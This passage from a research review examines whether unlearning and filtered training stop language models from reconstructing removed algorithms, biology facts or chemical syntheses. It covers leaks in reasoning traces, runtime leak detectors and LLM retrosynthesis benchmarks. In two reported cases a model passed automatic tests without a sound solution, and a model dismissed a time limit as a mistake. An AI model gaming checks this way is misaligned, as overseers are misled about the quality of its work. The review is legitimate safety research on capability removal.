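| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler: restore reordered text | 21.1% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
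| Strassen: multiply matrices | 60.9% | 62.5% | 88.3% |
| Hierholzer: use every road exactly once | 53.9% | 71.1% | 13.3% |
| Manacher: find the longest palindrome | 94.5% | 93.8% | 15.6% |
| Stoer–Wagner: split a network at least cost | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Hungarian: assign workers to jobs at least cost | 82.0% | 78.9% | 17.2% |

With step-by-step instructions, the unlearned model recovered most of the original's performance on the first five algorithms, or exceeded it. It could write these programs once it had the idea, so without hints it was probably missing the idea. On the other four, it succeeded in 6% to 17% of trials with full instructions, compared with 71% to 94% for the original. Following full instructions does not require remembering the algorithm, so unlearning must have damaged something besides the memory of it. Zhao and colleagues cite the effect of hints as evidence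 that the models kept their ability to program. This is true on average, but not for these four algorithms in Gemma.

Unlearning also did broader damage in some cases. Gemma originally scored 82.2% on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and averaged 68.0% after unlearning. It scored 53.3% after unlearning the Hungarian algorithm and 45.6% after unlearning the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform. A model with impaired mathematical ability may fail to rediscover an algorithm that it would otherwise find.

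The reward used in training is a further problem because it may have discouraged the models from deriving the algorithm as well as from recalling it. The judge was instructed to count a correct account of the algorithm's central mechanism as disclosure even when the model presented it as a fresh derivation, and some questions in the forget set were as general as how to solve the shortest path problem. The hints don't rule out this effect, because a model given the idea in the prompt doesn't have to come up with it.

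One failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm may show this effect. In the tenth round, Qwen3-4B-Thinking proposed processing points in order of their current distance, which is the algorithm's central idea. It then rejected the idea as belonging to a different algorithm, and was still submitting a slower method in the twentieth round. In a successful trial, the same model gave up in the first round and submitted a slow program in the third. In the fourth, it worked out that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the remaining points for the nearest one.

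Other weaknesses make recovery look easier than it was. These algorithms appear in countless textbooks and programs, and the researchers deliberately kept programming problems out of the forget set so as not to train the models to refuse them. A model could have lost its ability to talk about an algorithm and kept some memory of the code. Dijkstra's algorithm had the lowest forgetting rates of the 20, 72.1% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 73.8% in Gemma. Gemma's success rate on the problem rose from 52.3% before unlearning to 88.3% after it, which is hard to explain if the knowledge had gone. (The researchers unlearned each algorithm only once per model, so chance may account for part of such differences.)

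Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, since any knowledge left after unlearning can only help. But Gemma's results suggest that unlearning also does harm, so a model that had never read about the algorithm could invent it at a lower or higher rate.

This matters less than it may seem for a developer who plans to use unlearning, because their model would have similar remnants and similar damage, and users would get the combined effect. A model trained on filtered data would have neither, so the figures are a poorer guide to how it would behave. The models tested were also small, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings hold for larger models or for other sciences.

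### Blocking the name

In a second experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. At every step, they set the probability to zero for tokens that begin the name, its common misspellings or the names of related algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this blocked 42 tokens. They also tested two larger reasoning models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and gave no hints.

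The models still had the algorithms in their weights, but their success rates fell by between 19% and 39% of the original values. Gemma-4-12B went from solving the Stoer–Wagner problem in 93.0% of trials to never solving it. In one trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking replaced the algorithm with a simpler calculation that gave wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on names to retrieve knowledge. Part of the fall occurred because the blocked tokens include single letters and other word fragments that a model also needs for ordinary reasoning. Scores on AIME25 fell by an average of 6.0 points, and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 3.7.

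For their framework, *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, then test whether a model can reconstruct the solution. This also leaves the original knowledge in the weights, so a model may solve a puzzle by recognising the discovery behind it.

Blocking names reduced coverage most in the small models, from 95% to 80% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 100% to 90% in Gemma-4-12B. The two larger models still solved every problem at least once. Unlearning reduced the small models' coverage much further, to 50% and 55%, so it did more than break the link between an algorithm and its name. But the experiment also shows that a model can fail to produce knowledge it still has. Lower test scores after unlearning are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and higher success under a different prompt is weak evidence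 that the model re-derived it.

### More feedback and more attempts

When Zhao and colleagues removed the verifier, the models wrote less in each successive round and sometimes stopped working on the problem. The researchers call this thought collapse. One model decided that the problem's time limit must be a mistake and resubmitted the same slow program. In a test of Qwen3-4B-Thinking without hints, the recovery rate was 20.5% with no verifier, 30.1% when the model reviewed its own work, and 36.6% when a much stronger model reviewed it.

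Coverage was 50% in all three cases. Feedback helped the model complete algorithms it could already find some of the time, but not find new ones. Across 128 trials, every algorithm that Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered appeared in the first round of at least one trial, before any feedback. In most settings, coverage stopped rising after two to five rounds. The researchers suggest that the direction a model takes at the start of a trial largely determines whether it succeeds, so running more trials may widen coverage more than extending each one.

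If the trials are independent, a model that succeeds 2% of the time still has about an 8% chance of failing 128 times in a row. The nine failures therefore mean that recovery is rare, and someone who ran thousands of trials might see a few successes.

A general hint often helped more than feedback. With such a hint, at least one model recovered five of the nine missing algorithms, though success rates were only 0.8% to 25%. The hints for Strassen's method and three others had no effect until they gave full instructions. If a model is missing a single idea, a user or document that supplies it may make a removed result recoverable, even without stating the result.

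### Models that never read the answer

Unlearning causes most of the confounds in these experiments, so testing a model that has never read the answer avoids those. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) suggested testing rediscovery by giving an agent a large body of text and tools for handling bits, and asking it to find Huffman coding on its own. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed assembling everything published before special relativity appeared in 1905 and asking an AI system for ideas equivalent to the theory. It warns against hints in the prompt. The algorithm experiment has this weakness to some degree, since its problems state how fast a solution can be, and a time limit can point towards the method.

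Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test with a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, as the target. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) dates his proposal to early 2026. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a project called Machina Mirabilis has since attempted a test of this kind. The same paper suggests, as an alternative, building artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether a system can work them out. No model could have read those laws anywhere, which was also the advantage of the invented family in the deduction experiments.

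Some models have been trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on nothing published after 1930. Filtering by date is attractive because researchers do not have to decide which documents belong to the forget-closure. A cutoff before the discovery excludes all later text, including paraphrases and textbook explanations.

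In practice, some later text gets into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* was trained from a separate base because, according to its description, the standard version contained some material from after 1900. An old book may also have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give a book the wrong date. If such a model seemed to rediscover relativity, researchers would first need to check whether its training data included the theory.

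*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models trained on text from before various cut-off dates about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that later text got into the training data. A wrong answer is reassuring only if the model can recall earlier events, since a weak model would fail on both. Similarly, if a model was trained on filtered chemistry data, its low scores on the removed material mean little unless it does well on comparable material that the filter kept.

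Date filters also remove much more than the target. A model whose training data stops in 1930 lacks nearly a century of science, and its failure to make a discovery might reflect any part of that gap. A developer who filters out hazardous chemistry keeps modern textbooks, so the filtered model has far more to reason from. A success by a historical model would therefore be more relevant to chemical weapons than a failure.

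*InquiTree* (2026) also uses dates, but with current models and no filtering. It tests AI agents on research problems taken from 30 papers, some published before a model's training data ends and some after. The agents did worse on the later papers, and the researchers conclude that success on standard benchmarks may often depend on familiar material. This suggests that removing text can reduce performance even when a model is free to reason. But a removed synthesis may be easier to re-derive than a new research finding, because it may only require applying standard textbook reactions.

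### Why a synthesis is harder to check than a program

The algorithm experiment depends on automatic tests. Gemma recovered Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of links connecting all the points of a network, in four of 128 trials (3.1%). The algorithm counts as recovered because the tests identified those four within seconds. A chemist with 128 proposed syntheses, of which four would work, has no such test. One picked at random would have a 3% chance of working, and the chemist could confirm that it works only by carrying it out in a laboratory, with the right materials, equipment and skill.

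The experiment without a verifier removed the written explanations, but the models still learned whether each program had passed and, if not, whether it was wrong or too slow. It therefore does not show what would happen without an instant test. Qwen3-4B-Thinking found all its algorithms without needing feedback, so the lack of an instant test might be a bigger obstacle to a person recognising a correct synthesis than to a model proposing one. Experts can replace part of the test by ruling out proposals that break known rules.

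Even in programming, automatic tests need human review. Gemma once passed the tests for the majority vote problem with a program that checked 64 positions in the list, chosen by a fixed formula. The program worked on the test lists, but someone could construct a list on which it would fail. Zhao and colleagues inspected every accepted program by hand and did not count cases like this. They could do this because a careful reader can usually tell from the code alone whether a short program is correct. A chemist can find errors in a proposed synthesis by reading it, but cannot establish from reading alone that it will give the intended product in a useful amount.

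In other respects, chemistry may be easier to re-derive. The nine missing algorithms were original inventions, and several depend on a surprising idea, whereas a synthesis for an ordinary molecule can usually be proposed by combining known types of reaction. A model that keeps general chemistry may already have something like the general hint, which led to a few successes for most of the missing algorithms. A molecule may also have several workable syntheses, but Zhao and colleagues found no accepted program that met all the requirements with a different algorithm.

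But a synthesis requires practical detail that has no real counterpart in programming. A correct algorithm runs on any suitable computer, and the model that wrote it can often work out from the code why an earlier version failed. A plausible synthesis route, however, may still lack details that chemists had to discover by trial and error.

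## What happens when reasoning models are made to forget

In the algorithm experiment, the reasoning model rediscovered more than an ordinary model of the same size. A removed fact can also appear in a model's reasoning trace when the final answer leaves it out. Several research groups have therefore removed knowledge from reasoning models and then checked both their traces and their answers.

### Why older methods fall short

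For *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, researchers applied RMU to two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of biology articles, so the results do not cover chemistry. The models then answered WMDP questions, and another language model acted as a judge and sorted each trace into one of four categories:

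- irrelevant, repetitive or otherwise uninformative text
- knowledge relevant to the question or its answer
- correct elimination of a wrong option
- support for the correct option

The researchers counted every trace outside the uninformative category as a leak.

RMU cut answer accuracy from 61.8% to 30.7% on the Llama model and from 75.7% to 30.6% on the Qwen model, not far above guessing. But 19.7% of the Llama model's traces and 31.2% of the Qwen model's still leaked. In one published example, the model reached the correct option in its trace, then gave a different letter as its answer. A test that marks only the letter would count this as successful forgetting.

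The likely reason is that RMU applies its forgetting loss only to the hazardous documents. A reasoning trace is a different kind of text, in which the model compares options, revises earlier steps and starts again. RMU never trains on such text, so it may leave intact much of what the model can write in that form.

RMU also weakened the models' reasoning. Average accuracy across two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) fell from 65.7% to 48.9% for the Qwen model, but only from 52.7% to 49.5% for the Llama model. Negative preference optimization, one of the methods in the family experiments, did more damage and left the Qwen model scoring zero on all three tests. RMU's retain set may explain part of the decline. It came from Wikipedia articles, which contain few worked solutions, so the retention loss did little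 to protect step-by-step reasoning.

Under RMU, the Qwen model lost about 5 points on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, compared with 17 on the reasoning tests. A developer who checks a reasoning model only with an exam like MMLU could easily overlook a serious loss of reasoning skill.

The researchers tried two simple repairs: making the model skip its trace, and penalising words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a new reasoning step. Neither helped much. On the Qwen model, either repair reduced the share of leaking traces from 31.2% to about 28%, and the reasoning score fell slightly further.

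### Training on the traces themselves

The researchers' own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the traces. It splits each hazardous document into segments, has the model reason about each one, and collects the traces. Training then pushes the activations for those traces towards a random vector, as RMU does for the documents. To protect reasoning, the method also takes worked mathematics solutions and keeps the activations for them close to those of the original model. The complete loss is

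total loss = RMU loss + α × trace loss + β × reasoning loss

where α controls how strongly the method disrupts traces on the forgotten subject, and β how strongly it protects reasoning elsewhere. The table shows the results with and without the reasoning loss.

| Model and method | Leaking traces | Accuracy on WMDP | Mathematics and science | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
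| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without reasoning loss | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU without reasoning loss | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

R²MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the reasoning score, though it did no better than RMU at protecting general knowledge. Stopping leaks conflicts with preserving reasoning. When the researchers disrupted traces about biology without the reasoning loss, which protects other reasoning, the Llama model could no longer solve any of the mathematics or science problems. Traces on different subjects probably share much of their form, so training that disrupts one kind can disrupt them all. The protection also had to be strong, since the Llama model's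 accuracy on MATH-500 was 40.0% with β at 0.25 and 84.2% with β at 1.

The leak figures should be interpreted carefully because the judge's uninformative category includes gibberish. In the published examples, R²MU's traces on forgotten topics are strings of broken phrases that never form a coherent thought. A model that clearly explained that it didn't know would get the same score. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a similar problem in models that handle both images and text. Methods designed for ordinary models left leaks in the reasoning, while methods designed for reasoning models seriously damaged the reasoning itself.

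### Catching leaks while the model runs

Much of the later work uses a benchmark of invented facts. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) started with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors and added a reasoning trace to every answer. They trained the Llama reasoning model on this material, then made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of it. When they trained the model to answer "I don't know" but left the traces alone, it forgot the answers and kept the reasoning. In the 1% test, forgetting scored 0.92 out of 1 for the answers and 0.08 for the traces.

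*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test a system that has two trained parts but leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It defines the task as preventing the reasoning trace from revealing forgotten information or allowing it to be reconstructed indirectly.

A leak detector, a small classifier with 125 million parameters, reads the trace one sentence at a time, along with the question and up to two earlier sentences. It was trained on traces in which a larger language model had marked the first sentence that disclosed a forgotten fact. When the detector finds a leak, the system discards that sentence and everything after it, then appends a corrective embedding, a sequence of 16 learned vectors that take the place of words in the model's input. The model continues from there. The system repeats the check up to three times, then checks the answer.

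Maccoby and Wang trained the vectors with the loss

total loss = refusal loss + max(0, 5 − leak loss) + max(0, other loss − 1)

Each loss measures how unlikely a certain continuation is under the model. Training makes a refusal as likely as possible. It also makes the leaking text less likely until that text's loss reaches 5, when the middle term becomes zero and stops affecting training. The last term stops ordinary reasoning about other authors from becoming too unlikely. When Maccoby and Wang raised its margin from 1 to 3 or more, the model became incoherent more often.

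They compared REDaCT with five methods that change the weights: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text, training the model to reason its way to "I don't know", and R²MU. The table gives results on the Llama model with 10% of the authors removed (400 questions). Higher trace scores mean more complete forgetting. The last three columns break down the answers that did not leak.

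| Method | Answers without a leak | Trace forgetting | Retained knowledge | Invented facts | Coherent refusals | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19.0% | 0.302 | 0.770 | 94.7% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Gradient difference | 10.3% | 0.155 | 0.717 | 95.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Ascent with penalty | 23.0% | 0.368 | 0.745 | 92.4% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 0.196 | 0.660 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 18.2% |
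| R²MU | 100.0% | 0.999 | 0.549 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| REDaCT | 100.0% | 0.983 | 0.786 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The original model scored 0.787 on retained knowledge, so REDaCT caused almost no loss there. REDaCT increased response time by 5.9% on questions about forgotten authors and by 0.8% on others. On a second model, Qwen-7B, it again prevented every leak in the answers, and retained knowledge fell from 0.652 to 0.618.

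R²MU may have collapsed partly because Maccoby and Wang used the original paper's settings without adjusting them to the new material. But Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw the same collapse in a separate test, reported in *GUARD*. They scored the quality of replies about forgotten facts from 0 to 1, with penalties for repetition, broken structure and invented facts. R²MU scored between 0.02 and 0.03 on the Llama model and between 0.17 and 0.30 on the larger Qwen model.

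Some measures of forgetting give a good score to this kind of failure. R-TOFU's original trace score combines a judge's rating with two measures of how little the trace resembles the correct one, and gibberish scores well on both of those measures. On them, R²MU's collapsed output scored better than REDaCT's coherent refusals on 385 of the 400 questions, although neither contained the forgotten facts. Maccoby and Wang therefore used only the judge's rating.

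REDaCT also has limits as evidence about removal. The facts stay in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the detector can still get them. *STaR* (Zhou, Cong and colleagues, 2026) had already described a system that blocks sensitive words throughout the reasoning without changing any weights, although Maccoby and Wang believe REDaCT is the first method of its kind to intervene inside the trace. REDaCT's test of retained knowledge covers authors and general facts but not mathematics or science. Because the weights are unchanged, a loss of skill on unrelated questions is unlikely as long as the detector raises few false alarms, but Maccoby and Wang did not measure it.

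The evidence on reconstruction is also thinner than the definition of the task suggests. Maccoby and Wang wrote indirect questions, each drawing on about three forgotten answers with a common topic, and REDaCT prevented every leak in the final answers. But these questions only rearrange forgotten facts, so they don't test whether the model can deduce a forgotten fact from facts it was meant to keep. The detector was also trained on examples about every forgotten author. A detector for chemistry would have to recognise a workable synthesis that differs from the one the developer removed, which this experiment did not test.

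### Recalled or inferred

A removed fact that appears in a trace may be residual knowledge that the model recalled, or the model may have re-derived it.

Most of the leaks in R-TOFU were probably recalled. The authors in the dataset are fictional, so the model had little other knowledge from which to infer where they were born or which prizes they won. The model had also trained on the traces, and Maccoby and Wang note that it often reproduced them word for word.

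The WMDP traces are more ambiguous. A model that eliminates a wrong option may remember the hazardous text, or it may be applying ordinary biology. The judge's categories don't separate the two, since a single category covers "factual or inferential knowledge". R-TOFU's judge has the same limitation because it gives a single score for how far a trace retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer.

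Li, Yao and colleagues distinguish instead between traces that state the forgotten fact and traces that only imply it. In their example, the forgotten fact is that a man lives in Japan, and the trace mentions that he lives in Tokyo. Anyone could deduce the forgotten fact from what the model has kept, so the unlearning was superficial in the sense defined earlier. But the distinction concerns only what the trace contains, and a model whose trace only implies a fact may still have recalled that fact rather than deduced it.

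The wording of a trace does not reliably show where a fact came from. Suppose a developer has removed the synthesis of isoamyl acetate, and the model's trace reaches it from the molecule's name and the general rule for esters. The model may have worked this out, or it may have retained some memory of the recipe and produced a reasonable explanation to go with it. Conversely, a trace that only names the two ingredients could rest on an inference the model never wrote down. In the RMU example, the trace supported one option and the model answered with another, which is another reason not to treat the trace as a full record of how the model reached its answer.

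Yoon and colleagues found that some answers that seemed forgotten when the model reasoned at length came back when it wrote little or no reasoning. Written deduction can't explain those answers, so they were probably still stored. A fact that appeared only after long reasoning would be harder to interpret, because the model might have inferred it or might have recalled it after writing about related matters. Qian and colleagues found that forgotten knowledge was sometimes easier to recover through questions that require several steps than through direct ones, which is consistent with either inference or recall.

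A comparison with a model that was not trained on the fact would help more. R-TOFU includes such a model, the original Llama model before training on the fictional authors. Its answers to the forget-set questions scored 0.40 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.74 after training. An unlearned model that scores 0.40 may therefore retain none of the removed facts. For chemistry, the control would be a model trained from scratch on filtered data, as in the direct test described earlier. If it produced the removed fact about as often as the unlearned model did, the result could be explained without stored memory, although guessing might still account for some of it.

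Experimenters could also change the premises. In the invented family, they could remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child and then teach the model that Wyatt's mother is someone else. A model that infers the relationship should now name the new mother, while one that recalls it should still name Camila. This would be hard with the widely shared rules of real chemistry, but it could show how often reasoning models infer a removed fact when they can.

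### What it costs to block reconstruction

Yan and colleagues tried to make a model forget without breaking its reasoning. Their method, GUARD, collects reasoning traces that disclose a fact, has a language model rewrite each one so that it becomes uncertain and ends in a refusal, and trains the model on the result. When trained to forget 1% of the authors in the dataset, the Llama model scored 0.83 for forgetting in its answers, 0.63 for forgetting in its traces, and 0.92 for reply quality. R²MU scored 0.96 and 0.94 for forgetting, but 0.02 for quality. GUARD's replies were therefore far more coherent, but its traces disclosed more. The quality score favours the kind of reply that GUARD trains the model to write, and GPT-5.4-mini both rewrote the traces and judged the replies. The quality score was still at least 0.85 when other models rewrote the traces.

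In the same study, removing 5% of the authors lowered the average score on three tests of mathematics, general reasoning and science from 0.48 to 0.47 with GUARD and to 0.39 with R²MU. The drop for R²MU conflicts with the method's original results, which showed almost no loss on the Llama model. The two studies used different forget sets and partly different tests. Yan and colleagues' figure for R²MU may also be an error, because they list identical scores for it after two separate unlearning tasks.

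These results suggest a trade-off for methods that change the model's weights. Strongly disrupting the reasoning traces blocks nearly every disclosure, whether the model would have recalled the fact or inferred it, but leaves the model unable to reason coherently about the forgotten subject and may weaken its other skills. Gentler methods preserve the reasoning but allow more disclosures. R²MU's training loss for preserving reasoning shows that a developer can protect mathematics while disrupting biology, at least on the original tests, though these two subjects are fairly easy to tell apart.

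Hazardous chemistry is much closer to ordinary chemistry than to mathematics. A developer who used R²MU on chemical weapons material would probably need to protect chemical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, perhaps by adding worked problems in ordinary synthesis to the retain set. Those problems would also preserve the skills needed to re-derive a removed synthesis.

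## How well models and planners design syntheses of ordinary molecules

If a particular synthesis were removed from a language model, the model would need skill in designing syntheses to work it out again. Researchers can test that skill without removing anything, by asking for a plan to make an ordinary molecule, often a medicine. They can test either a retrosynthesis planner, which is software built for this task, or a general language model, which writes a plan from what it learned in training.

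### How a planner finds a route

*Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues, 2023) divides a planner into three parts. A one-step model proposes reactions that could produce a given molecule. A search algorithm strings these reactions together into a route. The third part is a list of building blocks, the compounds a route may start from, which can usually be bought from suppliers.

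Aspirin is a simple example because it is an ester, like the banana ester discussed earlier. A one-step model would probably suggest cutting the molecule at the ester bond, an imagined cut that chemists call a disconnection. This leaves salicylic acid and a small piece related to acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. If the list contains a suitable material for each piece, the planner stops with a one-step route. If salicylic acid were not on the list, the planner would apply the one-step model to it, and the model might suggest making it from phenol and carbon dioxide, as industry does.

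Larger molecules need more searching. If the one-step model makes 50 suggestions for every molecule, there are 2,500 possible sequences of two steps and 125,000 of three, not counting the extra pieces that most disconnections produce. A route needs only one disconnection for each molecule, but it must account for every resulting piece, so the search algorithm must choose which branches to explore. Retro\*, a widely used algorithm, estimates how hard each unfinished route would be to complete and works on the easiest. Monte Carlo tree search divides its time between branches that have given good results so far and branches it has hardly tried.

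### Where a planner keeps its knowledge

Many one-step models use templates, which are general patterns such as "an ester can come from an acid and an alcohol". Early planners relied on templates that chemists wrote by hand. *ASKCOS* (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses templates extracted by a program from databases of published reactions, and a neural network that learns which ones suit a given molecule. Other one-step models use no templates and learn to translate a product directly into the materials that could form it. Developers can retrain most of these models on other reaction data, such as a company's own laboratory records.

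Planners store their reaction data and rules outside the language model, so these stay the same if a developer filters a synthesis out of the language model's training data or makes the model unlearn it. This is also true of some systems that combine the two. In *RetroPlanner* (2026), a language model compares and reorders routes, but existing one-step models propose the reactions. Unlearning might change how the language model ranks the routes, but it wouldn't change which reactions the one-step models can propose.

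A planner's maintainers could also filter its data, but removing the record of one synthesis would leave the template in place, because a template is drawn from many ordinary reactions and applies to any molecule with the right group of atoms. Removing the template would have the same kind of drawback as removing the rule about esters from a language model.

A planner's training data also limits what it can do. Maziarz and colleagues took one-step models trained on a standard set of 50,000 reactions from US patents and tested them on Pistachio, a much larger and more varied collection. The models' 50 suggestions for each molecule included the recorded reaction nearly 100% of the time on the standard set, but less than 55% of the time on Pistachio.

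### What it means to solve a target

The usual measure for one-step models is top-k accuracy, the percentage of test molecules for which the recorded reaction is among the model's first k suggestions. Tu and colleagues list a template method with a top-1 accuracy of 45.2% and a top-10 accuracy of 83.5% on the patent set. Suggestions that don't match the recorded reaction may still work, because the data usually records only one or a few of a molecule's workable syntheses. Having the recorded reaction in the top ten also has limited value, since nobody has checked the other nine suggestions and the search may use any of them.

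For complete routes, researchers usually report the percentage of targets solved, meaning those for which the planner finds a route that ends entirely in building blocks. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, prefer the name "stock-termination rate", because the measure reflects only where a route ends, not whether its reactions would work. The percentage also depends on the list of building blocks, and the largest lists are more than a thousand times as long as the smallest.

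The planner that solved the most targets in one test, at 73.2%, did so partly with routes that used impossible chemistry. One route combined seven reactants in a single implausible step. The benchmark's reference route contained the same step, so the planner had reproduced an error in the data. A newer planner that avoided the step got no credit for the target.

In another test, on 500 targets with known routes from patents, the same planner solved 99.8% but found a known route for only 22.2%. Morgunov and Batista also counted a shortened version of the known route as a match if it started from a compound that suppliers sell, but they counted a workable route that nobody had recorded as a miss. If the patented routes work, the planner found a workable route for between 22.2% and 99.8% of the targets.

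Experts can also judge routes, as in *ChemiRise* (2021), which uses a four-level scale. Routes rated A need at most minor adjustments before a chemist can carry them out. Those rated B have a reasonable strategy but need major changes, those rated C are of little use, and D means that the planner found no complete route. Such reviews are laborious, so they usually cover few molecules, and experts may weigh cost, safety and ease of control differently. *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026) describes research on evaluating routes as "still relatively limited".

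### How errors compound

Small errors add up over a synthesis route. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a six-step route will be entirely right about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). For nine routes in ten to be entirely right, each step would have to be right about 98.3% of the time. *Solvent* (2026), a study of long synthesis plans, multiplies the scores for individual steps, so a single failed step reduces the whole route's score to zero.

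Planners find known routes less often as the routes get longer. Morgunov and Batista tested several planners on routes of two to five steps. One that used Monte Carlo tree search had the known route among its first ten suggestions for 75% of the two-step targets but only 15% of the five-step targets. For DirectMultiStep, a model that writes out an entire route at once, the figure fell from 75% to 52.5%. Morgunov is the main developer of DirectMultiStep. The planners that search step by step found almost none of the known routes of eight to ten steps. Some of this decline may be due to the measure, which counts valid alternative routes as misses, since longer syntheses allow more alternatives.

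The assumption of independent errors is too simple, because some molecules are difficult however a system approaches them. In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol a set of planning tools and 190 difficult targets. Its first route passed a check on the chemistry for 65.8% of the targets. If its next two routes had each had the same independent chance of passing, at least one of the three would have passed for 96% of the targets, but the actual figure was 75.3%.

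### Language models planning alone

Tests of general language models without planning tools have given very different results, partly because they use different measures. *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (March 2026) tested several on a benchmark called RetroBench, with their reasoning modes turned on where available. None scored above 1.9%, while a smaller model trained specifically for synthesis planning scored 39.7%. RetroBench requires an exact match with a recorded answer, so the general models may have proposed some workable routes that received no credit. The specialised model also had the advantage of training on similar data.

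Xie and colleagues instead judged whether the proposed chemistry made sense. In their audit, a program first checks that the molecules in a route are valid and that the route leads to the target. A language model, Claude Opus 5, then examines every step. If it rejects a step, the same model starts afresh and makes the strongest case it can that the step could work. The audit rejects the route only if this defence fails.

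They applied the audit to routes from Retro\* and to routes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without a planner. The targets were the 190 difficult molecules, 141 molecules from medicinal chemistry papers published in 2025, and 30 medicines approved between 2020 and 2024. The table shows how often each system returned a route and how often its first route passed.

| Targets | Retro\*: returned a route | Retro\*: passed | Language model alone: returned a route | Language model alone: passed |
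|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 difficult molecules | 85.8% | 73.7% | 98.9% | 32.1% |
| 141 from 2025 papers | 95.0% | 80.9% | 100.0% | 40.4% |
| 30 recent medicines | 86.7% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 30.0% |

The language model almost always produced a complete route, but most of its routes contained at least one step that failed the audit. Retro\* sometimes found no route, but the routes it found were much more likely to pass. The comparison is approximate because the two systems had different amounts of computing time.

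These figures probably understate what the best current models can do without tools. When the researchers gave both models the same planning tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's first routes passed for 66% to 77% of the targets, depending on the set, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's passed for 97% to 99%. Most of that improvement probably came from the model, since the tools were the same. The researchers did not test GPT-6.2 Astra without tools.

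The audit has had only a limited check. A researcher trained in synthetic chemistry reviewed 59 routes and agreed with the audit on 57, but the routes covered only six targets, and the reviewer could see the audit's verdict and reasons before judging.

### Familiar routes and new molecules

A language model that gives a good synthesis of a well-known medicine may have planned it or recalled it. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports that a specialised model matched the published result for 884 of 1,448 individual reactions, or 61%. Its example routes are for known medicines, including the antiviral remdesivir. Results like these show that a model is useful to chemists, but they can't distinguish planning from recall. A model should no longer recall a synthesis that its developer has removed, so tests on molecules new to the model are more relevant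 here.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the best such test of a general model in *Rachel*. They tested GPT-5.5 on one set of 120 molecules with known routes from patents and another of 25 difficult molecules used in biological research. The studies describing 24 of the 25 appeared in 2026, after the model's reported knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025.

The model first planned routes on its own, then planned them again in an environment called Rachel. Rachel carries out each chemical change the model proposes, checks the resulting structures, and records the plan so that the model can revise it. It provides some standard operations but no reference routes, and the model chooses the steps. A target counted as closed if the route was complete and a public database listed a supplier for every starting material.

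| Measure | 120 known targets | 25 difficult, mostly new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Closed by the model alone | 95 (79%) | 15 (60%) |
| Closed by the model with Rachel | 111 (93%) | 24 (96%) |
| Steps supported by two prediction models | 57.4% | 21.8% |

The last row comes from a separate check of the routes made with Rachel. Two models that predict reaction products received the starting materials for each step, and the step counted as supported if both listed the intended product among their top ten predictions. The 57.4% covers only the 58 known targets that all four compared methods had closed.

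GPT-5.5 could therefore connect most of the new molecules to available materials without having read how anyone had made them. It proposed most of the steps for these targets itself instead of using Rachel's standard operations. When Li, Jiang and colleagues replaced the model's choices with simple fixed rules on the known targets, the number closed fell from 111 to between 6 and 15.

But there is reason to doubt many of the new routes, because for nearly four in five steps, at least one of the prediction models did not predict the intended product. These models aren't a reliable test of whether a reaction works, since they were trained on past reactions and were given no reaction conditions. Even in the known routes from patents, they supported only 71.7% of the steps. The new targets were also harder, with routes averaging about 13 steps compared with 6 for the 58 known targets, so the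 difference in support can't be attributed to novelty alone. No chemist has reviewed the routes for the new targets, and nobody has tried them in a laboratory.

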